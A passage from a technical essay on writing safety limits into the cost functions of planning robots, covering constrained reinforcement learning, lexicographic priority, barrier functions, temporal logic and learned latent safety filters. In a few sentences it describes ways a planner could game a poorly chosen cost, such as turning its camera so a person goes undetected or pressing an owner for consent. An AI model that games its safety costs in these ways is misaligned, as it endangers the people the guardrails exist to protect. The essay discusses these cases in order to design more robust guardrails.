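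The budget limits an average, however, so an agent that maximises reward will use all of it if that increases its reward. In the two-route example, the kitchen has a task cost of 2 and an average guardrail cost of 3, while the hall has a task cost of 9 and a guardrail cost of 0. If the budget is 1, the best policy takes the kitchen at random on one errand in three. The average guardrail cost is then exactly 1, and the average task cost drops from 9 to about 6.7. The multiplier for this budget is 7/3, which makes the weighted sums of the two routes equal. A fixed weight therefore can't make the robot use the kitchen a third of the time. An adjustable multiplier moves above and below 7/3, so the robot switches between the routes and produces the right mixture.

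Whether a designer should be content with an average depends on what happens in the bad cases. Suppose the safety cost is the number of seconds the robot spends within a metre of a person. Out of 100 errands, 95 cost nothing, four cost 5 seconds each, and one costs 80 because the robot gets stuck beside the child. Here is how the robot fares under four versions of a ten-second limit:

| What the limit applies to | Condition | The robot's result | Within the limit? |
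|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean cost at most 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Probability | At most a 2% chance of exceeding 10 | 1% | Yes |
| Worst tail | Mean of the worst 5% at most 10 | 20 | No |
| Every trajectory | Cost at most 10 with probability 1 | 80 | No |

The measure in the third row is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. None of the four forbids the robot from coming near people, since even the last allows it to do so for ten seconds per errand. To forbid it entirely, the designer needs a limit on each step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish per-step limits that hold on average from those that hold with probability 1. Only the second kind matches the rule that the knife blade never comes within a metre of anybody.

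The stricter limits are also harder to check, because a planner that samples ten futures has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the errand where the robot gets stuck.

One can get a guarantee about probability from a limit on an average by counting unsafe steps. As Wachi and colleagues point out, the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the average number of unsafe steps, because every errand that goes wrong contributes at least one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the cost. For an errand of 20 states and a permitted risk of 1 per cent, each unsafe state costs 0.9995 and each safe one −0.0005. The total is then the number of unsafe states minus 0.01. If its average is at most zero, the risk is at most 1 per cent. (With discounting, the formula leaves a small error.)

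The converse doesn't hold. A robot that enters an unsafe area on one errand in 200 and stays for ten steps has a risk of 0.5 per cent, but it averages 0.05 unsafe steps per errand, which exceeds the limit. The method also works only if the safety cost stays a separate constraint. If it is added to the task cost with a fixed weight, the subtracted 0.01 shifts every plan's total equally and doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost.

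Enforcing a limit on every trajectory requires tracking the budget as the agent uses it. *Saute RL* (2022) does this by adding the remaining budget to the state and making the cost infinite once the budget runs out. Any policy with a finite average cost then stays within the budget with probability 1. The practical version replaces infinity with a large number, which is usually a good approximation but turns the limit back into a penalty. For LeCun's agent, adding the remaining budget to the state may be the more useful part of the idea, because a cost computed only from the latent state can't enforce a budget unless that state includes how much the agent has already used.

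### Strict priority between objectives

A designer can also rank the safety cost above the task cost instead of limiting it. In this *lexicographic* ordering, the planner compares plans by safety cost first and uses the task cost only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words with the same first letter. The van first minimises its excess speed and then, among the plans with no excess, minimises (v − 10)². It drives at 6, and would still do so if the target rose from 10 to 20.

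The ordering also lets a planner choose a plan when none satisfies the hard constraint. If the brakes are too weak to hold the van below 7 on a steep hill, no plan satisfies the limit, but a planner with ranked objectives drives at 7. Chen and colleagues use the same rule as a fallback. When no setting keeps a room within the comfort band, their controller minimises the violation first and the cost second.

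In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain why such a ranking can't be represented by a single number. They start from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions acts as if maximising the average of a single number. One of these conditions, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

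Shakerinava and colleagues propose an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Let A be a glass of water after 10 seconds, B a glass of water after 40 seconds, and C an injured child. A gamble between A and C is then worse than B if C has any chance of happening, and better otherwise. It is never exactly as good as B, so continuity fails. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences which meet the other three conditions can still be represented numerically, but by a list of numbers compared in order, starting with the first.

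With one catastrophic outcome, it is enough to rank options first by the probability of staying safe and then by average reward. In the paper's example, an agent has four steps to cross a map on which some places carry a 10 per cent risk. From one starting point, it gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another, both directions are equally risky, so it goes right for the reward. Unlike an infinite cost, this ordering still distinguishes a small risk from a large one.

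Ties in risk are rare. If the kitchen carries a risk of 1.1 in a million and the hall a risk of 1.0 in a million, the robot takes the hall even if it adds an hour. Staying on the charger is probably safer than either, so the robot may never fetch any water. When trained networks estimate the risks, two estimates will almost never be equal, and estimation errors will often decide the plan. Shakerinava and colleagues list some earlier algorithms that allow a fixed amount of slack, so that plans with nearly the same risk count as tied. This makes the method usable, but someone has to decide how much risk is negligible.

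### What one summed cost can't express

A reward or cost is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state), as LeCun's cost does. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can express.

A Markov reward can't express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy. The reason is easier to see in a case with two states and the same two actions in each, where the agent should take a different action in each state but either assignment is acceptable. For both acceptable policies to be optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state. Taking the same action in both states is then optimal too, which violates the task.

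A household robot could face a rule like this, for instance to pass everyone on the same side so that people know what to expect. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the results of Abel and colleagues apply to rewards that use the same set of states as the environment. If the state also records which side the robot chose first, a simple cost can express the rule. In LeCun's agent, the latent state would hold this record, and training would have to preserve it.

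Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists in a given small environment. In nearly all the settings they tried, some randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies had no suitable reward, so such cases are not mere oddities. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. This is probably the more worrying result for an immutable cost, which has to work in every kitchen.

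Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider agents with several rewards, such as one for safety and one for the task. They prove that a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the intended order only if that order comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. Except in trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot express strict priority of one reward over another, or a constraint, under which the agent must first reach a threshold on one reward and then maximise another.

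This is consistent with the van example, where a linear penalty reproduced the speed limit exactly, because the penalty gets only the best plan right. With a target of 10 and a weight of 8, driving at 7 costs 9 + 8 = 17, while driving at 5 costs 25. If the planner finds only these two plans, it chooses to speed. A weight of 100 corrects this mistake, but driving at 6.05 still costs less than driving at 5. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that any fixed, non-random policy is optimal under some reward. They care about the whole ranking because agents in complex environments rarely find the optimum, and the same is true of a planner that stops after a limited search.

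A cautious agent might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is better on average. Skalse and Abate also show that, with the usual discount factors, no Markov reward reproduces the standard formulas for this kind of caution in every environment. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward doesn't take into account. LeCun suggests adding some of the variance to the average cost, which avoids the problem because the planner applies this adjustment to whole plans. The designer therefore can't ensure this caution by fixing the cost terms alone.

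The same goes for instructions about what the agent is able to do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A designer could list every state in a known building from which there is a way back and penalise all the others, but the list would be wrong in another building.

### When a penalty is good enough

Ramirez and colleagues make two further objections to fixed weights, and both also apply to penalties on the excess. First, weights are hard to tune. Finding a weight that made a network use half of its parameters took seven training runs. In another test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70 per cent to one class. None of 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude came within a percentage point of that target, while an adjustable multiplier did so with 15 of 20 step sizes and added only about 5 per cent to the computing time. The classifier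 trained with a multiplier was 84 per cent accurate at the target, compared with 74 per cent for the one trained with the fixed weight that came closest. The comparison slightly favours multipliers because, as the paper concedes, a finer search might have found a weight that worked.

Tuning takes less computation for a planning agent, which can test a new weight by planning again instead of retraining. But people can tune the weight only for tasks they have anticipated, and Chen and colleagues' results in unseen buildings are an example of what may happen on other tasks.

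The other objection is about accountability. Anyone can check the van's speed against a limit of 6 metres per second, and can see that raising the limit to 7 relaxes it. Lowering the limit's weight from 28 to 20 also relaxes it, but looks like routine tuning. An inspector who read the van's intrinsic cost would find both the limit and its weight, but would also need to know the task to tell whether the weight is large enough to enforce the limit.

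There are also practical reasons to use penalties, and Ramirez and colleagues accept many of them. Penalties need no special solver, and they suit things that are matters of degree. Power use belongs in a weighted sum, for example, because nobody wants a robot to treat a given battery level as a hard limit. A penalty also still works when the limit cannot be met. If the van enters the zone at 9 metres per second, a hard constraint on the next instant has no solution, while a penalty makes the van brake. Chen and colleagues found that penalties did up to 28 per cent better when they rescored their buildings as if comfort were worth less than its shadow price. At that lower value, meeting the comfort requirement in full was no longer worthwhile.

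For a rule about how close a knife may come to a child, it is better to reject any plan predicted to break the limit and, if every plan would break it, to choose the one with the smallest violation. The points above give little reason to trade that distance off against the task cost instead. Both steps require the planner to keep the guardrail cost separate from the task cost. LeCun's planner could compute both costs as it does now, but it would have to compare the guardrail costs before adding any costs together.

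## Physical limits and rules over time as differentiable terms

Each guardrail term needs a formula that turns predicted states into a number, whether the planner adds guardrail costs to the task cost or compares them first. Engineers can write that formula themselves when the rule concerns measurable quantities such as force, temperature, speed and distance.

### Hinges and distances

Most limits of this kind have the same form. Let g(s) be the amount by which state s exceeds the limit. The cost is then the *hinge*

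max(0, g(s))

which is zero while the state complies and rises in proportion to the excess. The linear speed penalty for the delivery van was a hinge with g(s) = v − 6. If a gripper may squeeze a glass with at most 12 newtons, g(s) is the force minus 12, so a grip of 15 newtons costs 3 and a grip of 8 costs nothing. For a minimum distance of one metre, g(s) is 1 minus the distance.

The hinge has a gradient of zero inside the permitted region, so the guardrail doesn't interfere with tasks that already comply. But the planner also gets no signal that it is nearing the limit. A grip of 11.9 newtons has the same cost as a grip of 2 newtons, so if the world model underestimates the force by 0.2 newtons, the real grip exceeds the limit. A designer can start the hinge at 10 newtons to leave room for error.

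The ordinary distance to a solid object is zero everywhere inside it. If a draft plan takes the arm through a cupboard, the gradient there is also zero and gives the planner no direction out. *Signed distance* counts depth inside the object as negative. A point 10 centimetres outside the cupboard has a signed distance of 0.1 metres and a point 10 centimetres inside has −0.1, so the planner can follow the gradient to the nearest surface. That surface is sometimes the wrong one. If the plan puts the gripper 12 centimetres deep in a wall 20 centimetres thick, the gradient leads out through the far side.

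Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, also point out that a distance limit has no effect on a plan until the robot could reach the obstacle within the planning horizon. If a robot plans one second ahead and moves at 2 metres per second, a wall doesn't affect its plan until it is 2 metres away. Planning further ahead would help, but it takes more computing time.

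### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h(s) is positive in permitted states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Instead of only requiring h to stay positive, the designer restricts how fast it may fall:

h(next) ≥ (1 − a) h(now)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1, the share of the remaining margin that the robot may use up in one step. If h is the distance to a wall and a = 0.25, a robot 2 metres away must still be at least 1.5 metres away after one step, 1.125 metres after two and about 0.84 metres after three. It can get arbitrarily close to the wall but never reaches it. If each step takes half a second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but only 0.2 metres per second from 40 centimetres away.

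The condition also makes the robot correct a violation. If the robot is already 0.4 past the limit, h is −0.4 and its next value must be at least −0.3, so the robot must undo at least a quarter of the violation at each step. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) show in *Control Barrier Functions* that, in continuous time, a controller that meets the corresponding condition keeps the system in the safe set and brings it back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. They trace the idea to the mathematician Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system stays inside a set exactly when h never falls at the boundary. The modern version applies throughout the set, so the robot slows down before it reaches the boundary.

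The value of a decides how early the controller intervenes. According to *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a setting of 1 only checks that the next state is permitted, while settings near 0 make the controller intervene early and gently. Zeng and colleagues tested several values in a simulation of a robot steering round a circular obstacle with a radius of 1.5 metres. With an ordinary distance limit and a horizon of five steps, the planner could not find a solution close to the obstacle. With horizons of 7, 15 and 30 steps, the robot reached the goal but grazed the obstacle each time. With the barrier condition, five steps were enough, and the robot kept 1.48 metres away at a = 0.1, 0.44 metres at 0.3 and 0.11 metres at 0.5. Each of these five-step plans took about 0.03 seconds to compute, half as long as a 30-step plan with the distance limit.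 Grazing the obstacle did no harm in the simulation because the planner had an exact model, but with a learned world model, a plan that grazes an obstacle will sometimes hit it.

A small value of a can make the condition impossible to meet, because robots have momentum. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the wall, moving at 3 metres per second, and its brakes can take off 1 metre per second each second. It needs 4.5 metres to stop. The distance is still positive, so a barrier function equal to the distance shows no violation, although a collision is already certain. The designer should subtract the stopping distance:

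h = d − v² / (2b)

where d is the distance, v the speed towards the wall and b the maximum braking. This gives 2 − 4.5 = −2.5. A good barrier function therefore depends on the robot's brakes as well as on the wall, and a heavier load changes it. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* notes that such functions are generally difficult to derive by hand. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, provide tests for whether safety conditions and actuator limits are compatible throughout a region, and identify conflicts that no tuning can resolve. Their results cover systems with linear dynamics, which a learned model of a kitchen won't have.

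Engineers usually enforce the condition with a *safety filter*, a projection like the one that Chen and colleagues applied to their heating policies. If the planner outputs a movement of 0.8 metres towards the wall from 2 metres away, the filter shortens it to 0.5 metres. The filter leaves sideways movements unchanged.

To put the condition into an intrinsic cost, a designer can apply a hinge to it, as *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) does:

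C · max(0, (1 − a) h(previous) − h(now))

where C sets the size of the penalty. The movement of 0.8 metres costs 0.3 C, although it ends 1.2 metres from the wall and a plain distance hinge would charge nothing. The term needs two consecutive states, so *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* stores the previous state alongside the present one, and LeCun's agent could do the same.

A hinge on the barrier condition is still a penalty, with the usual problem of choosing its weight. *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses such a term in a planner that samples random variations of a plan and gives more influence to those with lower cost. According to the paper, the resulting plan may still break the barrier condition, and a safety filter could be added after the planner. That filter would be outside the cost module, so an agent relying on it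 would no longer get its safety from the intrinsic cost alone.

### Rules about a whole plan

Other rules concern the order or timing of events, such as "put the knife down before opening the door". *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for writing such rules about measured quantities. It gives each plan a margin of satisfaction as well as a true-or-false result. The margin is positive if the plan follows the rule and negative if it doesn't.

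In an example plan with three predicted steps, the knife blade is 1.3, 1.1 and 1.5 metres from the nearest person. Under the rule "always at least one metre", the margins at the three steps are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. "Always" takes the minimum over time, so the plan's margin is 0.1. A second rule is "eventually within 0.2 metres of the chopping board". If the blade is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05 metres from the board, the margins are −0.7, −0.2 and 0.15. "Eventually" takes the maximum, so the plan's margin for this rule is 0.15.

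"And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. In this example, the plan satisfies both rules with a margin of 0.1. Designers can nest these operators to write rules such as "whenever somebody is within two metres, the robot puts the knife down within five steps". The guardrail term is the hinge max(0, −margin).

When "and" combines margins in different units, the gradient depends on the choice of units. If a plan has a distance margin of 0.1 metres and a force margin of 2 newtons, "and" returns the smaller number, 0.1, and the planner works on the distance. If the distance is measured in centimetres instead, its margin is 10, so "and" returns 2 and the planner works on the force. The units don't change whether the plan satisfies the constraints, but a designer still has to decide how many newtons to treat as equal to one centimetre.

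*Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) showed how to turn any such formula into a graph of simple operations, from which deep learning software can compute gradients. The method worked through a plan one step at a time. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) process all steps at once in *STLCG++*. They timed both methods on six formulas and plans of up to 512 steps. On a graphics processor, the new method cut the median computing time by 78 to 94 per cent with one software library and by 91 to 98 per cent with another. This speedup makes it more practical to check a formula while a robot is moving.

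Kapoor and colleagues also planned a path of 51 steps with a hinge on the negative margin. The simulated robot had to stay in a target region during a time window and reach a goal at some point. The optimiser could adjust both the path and the window, with a small incentive to keep the window long. During optimisation, the window shrank from 68 to 47 per cent of the plan. An adjustable window is useful if the person who sets a goal has only a rough idea of the timing. It would be a bad idea in a guardrail, because the planner could shorten the period in which the limit applies.

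A second experiment used a diffusion model, which generates a path by gradually removing noise from random numbers. At each stage, the gradient of the margin steered the path towards compliance. For one formula, 52 per cent of the generated paths complied, and for another, 62.5 per cent did. Kapoor and colleagues say that this kind of guidance does not guarantee compliance. They give no rate for the model without guidance, so it is hard to tell how much the guidance helped.

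Model-predictive control makes deadlines harder to enforce because the robot keeps replanning. Suppose the rule is "reach the charger within 20 steps" and the robot replans after each step. If the count restarts with each plan, the robot gets another 20 steps every time and can put off charging until the battery is flat. The designer needs to tie the deadline to a clock that keeps running between plans. Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control does this with barrier functions that depend on time as well as on the state. For the charger, the permitted distance could shrink by 0.45 metres per step, from 10 metres at the start to 1 metre at step 20. The robot must then be within 5.5 metres at step 10, however often it has replanned.

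### Smoothing errors

The exact minimum is an awkward function for a planner that uses gradients. With margins of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, only the second step has a gradient. Once the planner has improved that step, the minimum may jump to another one. Designers therefore often replace the minimum with a smooth function that takes all steps into account. Its *sharpness*, τ, determines how closely it follows the true minimum. Kapoor and colleagues describe two common choices:

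log-sum-exp: −(1/τ) log Σᵢ exp(−τmᵢ)

softmax-weighted mean: Σᵢ mᵢ exp(−τmᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(−τmᵢ)

where mᵢ is the margin at step i. With a sharpness of 10, they give these results:

| Margins | True minimum | Log-sum-exp | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.130 |
| −0.01, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.061 | 0.034 |
| 0.2 at each of 20 steps | 0.2 | −0.100 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the blade comes a centimetre too close at the first step. The weighted mean is positive, so a hinge on it gives zero penalty despite the violation. The mean turns negative only when the sharpness is above about 27.

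Log-sum-exp catches this violation because it never exceeds the true minimum. But it can be too low by up to log(N)/τ for a plan of N steps, which is 0.3 for 20 steps. In the third row, this error makes it reject a plan that keeps clear throughout. For "eventually", which needs a smooth maximum, log-sum-exp can be too high by the same amount. If a plan misses its target by 0.2 at each of 20 steps, log-sum-exp gives a margin of +0.1, which wrongly indicates success.

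The weighted mean can also fall when a margin grows. In the first row, moving the blade 10 centimetres further away at the first step raises that margin from 0.3 to 0.4 but lowers the mean from 0.130 to 0.121. The larger margin gets less weight, so the second step, where the margin is smaller, counts for more. A planner that optimises the mean may therefore move the blade closer to somebody when it was well clear.

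Applying the weighted mean step by step makes the problem worse, as Kapoor and colleagues explain, because the function repeatedly softens the values it processes first. For the margins in the second row, the result is 0.043 if the violation is processed first and 0.017 if it is processed last, compared with 0.034 when all three margins are processed together. The older method works backwards in time, so it would soften a violation at the end of a plan the most. Log-sum-exp gives the same result in any order.

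A common remedy is to start with a low sharpness and raise it during the search. A planner can also use the smooth margin only to find a plan, then compute the exact minimum before the robot moves. The exact check needs no gradient and takes almost no time.

### Degrees of truth

*Differentiable logic* is a broader family of methods for giving logical formulas usable gradients. Many of them replace true and false with a degree of truth between 0 and 1, as in fuzzy logic. "And" can be defined for these degrees in several ways, which all give the same result when each statement is entirely true or entirely false. For degrees in between, different definitions can lead a planner to change its plan in different ways.

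For example, take the rule "the blade is covered and the arm is slow", where the first part is true to degree 0.9 and the second to degree 0.4:

| Definition of "and" | Value | Gradient for "covered" | Gradient for "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of x and y | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Product, xy | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Łukasiewicz, max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

With the minimum, the planner only slows the arm. With the product, it mostly slows the arm but also covers the blade a bit more. With the Łukasiewicz operator, it puts equal effort into both. But if the degrees are 0.4 and 0.5, the Łukasiewicz value and its gradient are both zero, so the planner has no gradient to follow when the robot is breaking both parts of the rule. The product works poorly for long lists of conditions. Twenty conditions that are each half true have a product of about one in a million, with a gradient almost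 as small.

The definition of "if" matters more for safety. In the rule "if a person is near, the blade is covered", suppose "near" is true to degree x = 0.9 and "covered" to degree y = 0.2. One definition of "if" is max(1 − x, y). Its value here is 0.2, and a small change can raise it only by covering more of the blade. Another definition is 1 − x + xy, which gives 0.28. Its gradient is 0.9 for "covered" and −0.8 for "near", so the planner can raise the value almost as much by making "near" less true. The robot might do this safely by backing away, but it might also crowd the person out of the kitchen or turn its camera so that the detector no longer registers them. The first definition has the same problem when the blade is barely covered. If y is 0.05, only "near" has a nonzero gradient.

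Other translations use costs instead of degrees of truth. They can add the costs of two violations for "and" and multiply them for "or", so the total is zero exactly when the plan satisfies the rule. Suppose the robot must either cover the blade or keep its distance, and the two violations have costs of 0.5 and 0.2. The product is 0.1, and its gradient is larger for the violation with a cost of 0.2, so the planner mainly reduces that one, which is closer to compliance. But when both costs have shrunk to 0.01, their product is 0.0001 and the gradient is only 0.01 for each. A modest task cost can then outweigh it, much as with the van's squared penalty.

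### Learning from formulas in a simulator

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) tested how much a usable gradient helps. Linear temporal logic applies operators such as "always" and "eventually" to statements that are either true or false at each step. Software converts a formula into an *automaton*, a state machine whose state records how much of the rule the robot has fulfilled so far.

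This record would suit an agent like LeCun's, which scores one state at a time. To compute a signal temporal logic margin for one of the simulated robots, a learner would have to store 37 numbers for each of 1,024 steps, almost 38,000 in all, whereas the automaton for that robot's rule has four states.

An automaton normally jumps from one state to another, which leaves no gradient. Bozkurt and colleagues instead give each statement a probability, using the smooth curve 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin. They multiply these probabilities, as in the product version of "and", and keep a probability for each state of the automaton. The units matter here too. With lengths in centimetres, a statement that holds by 5 centimetres gets a probability of 99.3 per cent, and one that fails by 5 centimetres gets 0.7 per cent. In metres, the probabilities would be 51 and 49 per cent. A steeper curve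 approximates the rule more closely, but its gradient nearly vanishes away from the limit.

A car braking from 10 metres per second illustrates the difficulty. Parking areas lie 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 40 metres ahead, with grass in between. The car must stop in a parking area without ever touching the grass. Any constant braking between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared succeeds. At 1.5, the car stops in the further parking area, but only after crossing the grass. Even the smoothed reward is nearly flat except close to 2.5 and 5, so a learner needs precise gradients to find a braking rate that works.

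The main experiments simulated a cart balancing a pole and three walking robots, with one, two and four legs. The walking robots had to keep their bodies above a critical height at all times, return repeatedly to a safer height, speed up, and then stop. The experiments compared two learning algorithms that used the simulator's gradients with two that learned from trial and error alone. Each ran five times for up to 100 million steps. The score, between 0 and 1, approximated the probability of satisfying the formula.

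The gradient algorithms scored above 0.8 within 20 million steps on the cart and the one-legged robot. They scored above 0.9 on the two-legged robot. One of the trial-and-error algorithms failed on the cart in all five runs, and the other needed the full 100 million steps on the one-legged robot. To check that the smooth reward was responsible, Bozkurt and colleagues gave the gradient algorithms the original reward with jumps. With that reward, the gradient algorithms mostly did worse than the trial-and-error algorithms, and learned nothing reasonable on the two-legged and four-legged robots. With much simpler formulas, all four algorithms scored above 0.9.

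This is good evidence that a differentiable version of a rule is easier to learn from, but weaker evidence that an agent will follow the rule, since a score of 0.9 would be poor for a safety limit. The score also doesn't distinguish a robot that falls from one that fails to stop. The experiments trained reactive policies with exact simulated physics, whereas LeCun's agent would plan with a learned model. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest that barrier functions or model-predictive control may handle safety limits better, and that designers could combine them with temporal logic for the rest of the task.

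### Counts, permissions and missing sensors

Some rules are clear but still don't suit gradients. Suppose a care robot may give a patient at most three painkillers a day. The number of pills changes in whole steps. A designer could smooth the count by letting the planner consider fractions, but then the planner may propose half a pill at each of six times. That plan complies because the total is three, but if the robot can only dispense whole pills and rounds each half up, the patient gets six. An automaton with a state for each pill counts correctly, but the choice of when to give one is still discrete, so searching over whole pills is safer.

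Permissions are discrete as well. For the rule "enter the bedroom only with the owner's consent", the owner has either agreed or not. This is easy to handle if the planner treats the answer as fixed, because the cost can include a hinge on the signed distance to the bedroom only when the owner hasn't agreed. It is harder when the world model predicts how the robot's behaviour affects the answer. If a designer then smooths consent into a degree between 0 and 1, its gradient pushes the planner towards whatever makes the consent signal more likely, which might include pestering the owner.

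Bozkurt and colleagues discuss a similar case, "the light is red". If the colour depends on something continuous, such as time, a designer can usually smooth it. If it comes from a separate system that switches between states, their method doesn't readily apply. They avoid some of these problems by rewording the rule, for example by replacing a low-battery warning with "battery level below 20 per cent". This works because the warning depends on an underlying quantity, the battery level, but consent has no comparable quantity behind it.

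Other rules contain a term that no sensor measures. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, consider a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it away. Making every movement correctly doesn't establish that the cup is clean, so the designer needs an observable test of cleanliness. Ordinary physical limits can have the same problem. A camera image shows an object's shape but may leave its weight and friction uncertain, so a robot without a force sensor can't be sure it is keeping to a 12-newton limit.

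In LeCun's design, even a distance has to be recovered from the unlabelled latent state. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a state may compress information about hazards or make it hard to audit. A model trained to predict reward can represent two situations the same way even when they differ in something that determines which action is safe. World models that represent objects and space explicitly make distances easier to read, but they depend on detecting and tracking the objects and can miss rare or hidden ones. For most household rules, somebody would therefore have to train a network to estimate the distance or cleanliness before any of these formulas could use it.

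## Constraints learned from labels, demonstrations and language

Nobody has a formula that predicts whether a robot lifting an open bag of sweets will spill them, because the outcome depends on where each sweet lies and how the bag will fold, and no sensor measures either. People can still tell from a photograph whether sweets have fallen out. Researchers use such judgements, which may come as labels, demonstrations or written instructions, to train a model that scores violations. They then freeze the model and use its score in place of a hand-written formula.

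### Labelled images of failure

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a term of this kind for a robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 sequences of images and movements. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, a person used it to pick up the bag cleanly in 150, and a person spilled Skittles on the table in the other 150. They used the recordings to train DINO-WM, the world model from LeCun's 2026 slides. They then labelled by hand the images in which Skittles had visibly fallen out.

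These labels trained a classifier ℓ, a small network that turns a latent state z into one number, which should be positive for safe states and negative for failures. The training loss for each image is

safe image: max(0, δ − ℓ(z))

failure image: max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

Both terms are hinge losses. If δ is 0.5, a safe image that scores 0.7 adds nothing to the loss, and one that scores 0.2 adds 0.3. An image of a spill that scores 0.2 adds 0.7. Without δ, the network could reach zero loss by scoring every image zero. After training, max(0, −ℓ(z)) can serve as a guardrail term with a usable gradient.

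A classifier that recognises spilled sweets reacts too late, however. If the robot yanks the bag up by its closed end, there is a moment when no sweets have fallen but nothing can stop them. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compute a second quantity, the value V, using a method from control theory called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability:

V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(state after a))

V is the lowest score the robot will ever reach from state z if it does its best to avoid failure. A negative V means failure is already unavoidable.

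Suppose the bag scores 0.9 at rest and 0.6 after a gentle lift. The robot can leave it in either position indefinitely, so V is also 0.9 at rest and 0.6 after the lift. After a yank, the classifier still gives 0.5, but every possible movement then leads to a spill that scores −0.8, so V is −0.8. LeCun's planner adds costs over time, so it could choose a plan that includes a spill if the plan also has many low-cost steps. V depends only on the worst moment, so later steps cannot make up for a spill.

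A latent state in DINO-WM has almost 100,000 numbers, far too many to calculate V exactly. Nakamura and colleagues instead trained one network to approximate V and another, the safety policy, to choose the action that keeps V highest. Both learned entirely from futures that the world model predicted, so training them required no more real spills. During use, a safety filter predicts the state that the next action will produce. If that state's V is above 0.3, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

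To test the filter, the researchers trained a policy to lift the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts, often losing most of them. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The improvement looks real, but with so few lifts the filtered spill rate could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a half. A better policy dropped one sweet in 15 lifts with the filter and one in 15 without it, so the filter didn't hinder it.

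In a second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. Its policy had been trained with an ordinary penalty for toppling, whose weight the researchers had tuned, but still toppled a block in 36 per cent of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20 per cent, and the arm lifted the green block in all the other runs. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier's score turned negative only at step 28, when they lay flat. A rival filter, which blocked actions above a chosen level of estimated risk, was hard to tune. Lowering the permitted risk from 10 to 5 per cent reduced toppling only from 28 to 22 per cent, but raised the share of unfinished tasks from 4 to 70 per cent.

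### Hazards missing from the training data

The Skittles filter also worked with green and purple bags and on a black tablecloth, none of which had appeared in training. It failed with bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised these as bags of sweets, but that the world model couldn't predict how they would move.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a small example of how such predictions can go badly wrong. A world model was trained to predict a simulated car's movements from data in which the car never entered one dangerous zone. Given a series of actions that led into the zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. If V is learned from predictions like this, driving into the zone looks harmless.

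Seo and colleagues add several networks that all predict the next latent state but start training from different random weights. When the networks disagree strongly, the state is probably unlike the world model's training data, and the filter treats it as a failure, just as it treats a spill. The researchers set the disagreement threshold using familiar recordings, so that few of them would cause a false alarm.

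In 1,000 simulated runs, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. It failed in 41 per cent of runs without a filter, 30 per cent with the ordinary latent filter and 20 per cent with the new one. But the new filter also overrode 38 per cent of actions, compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary one, and left 8 per cent of tasks unfinished, compared with 1 per cent. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar situations, and that networks trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake.

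### A constraint given as a picture

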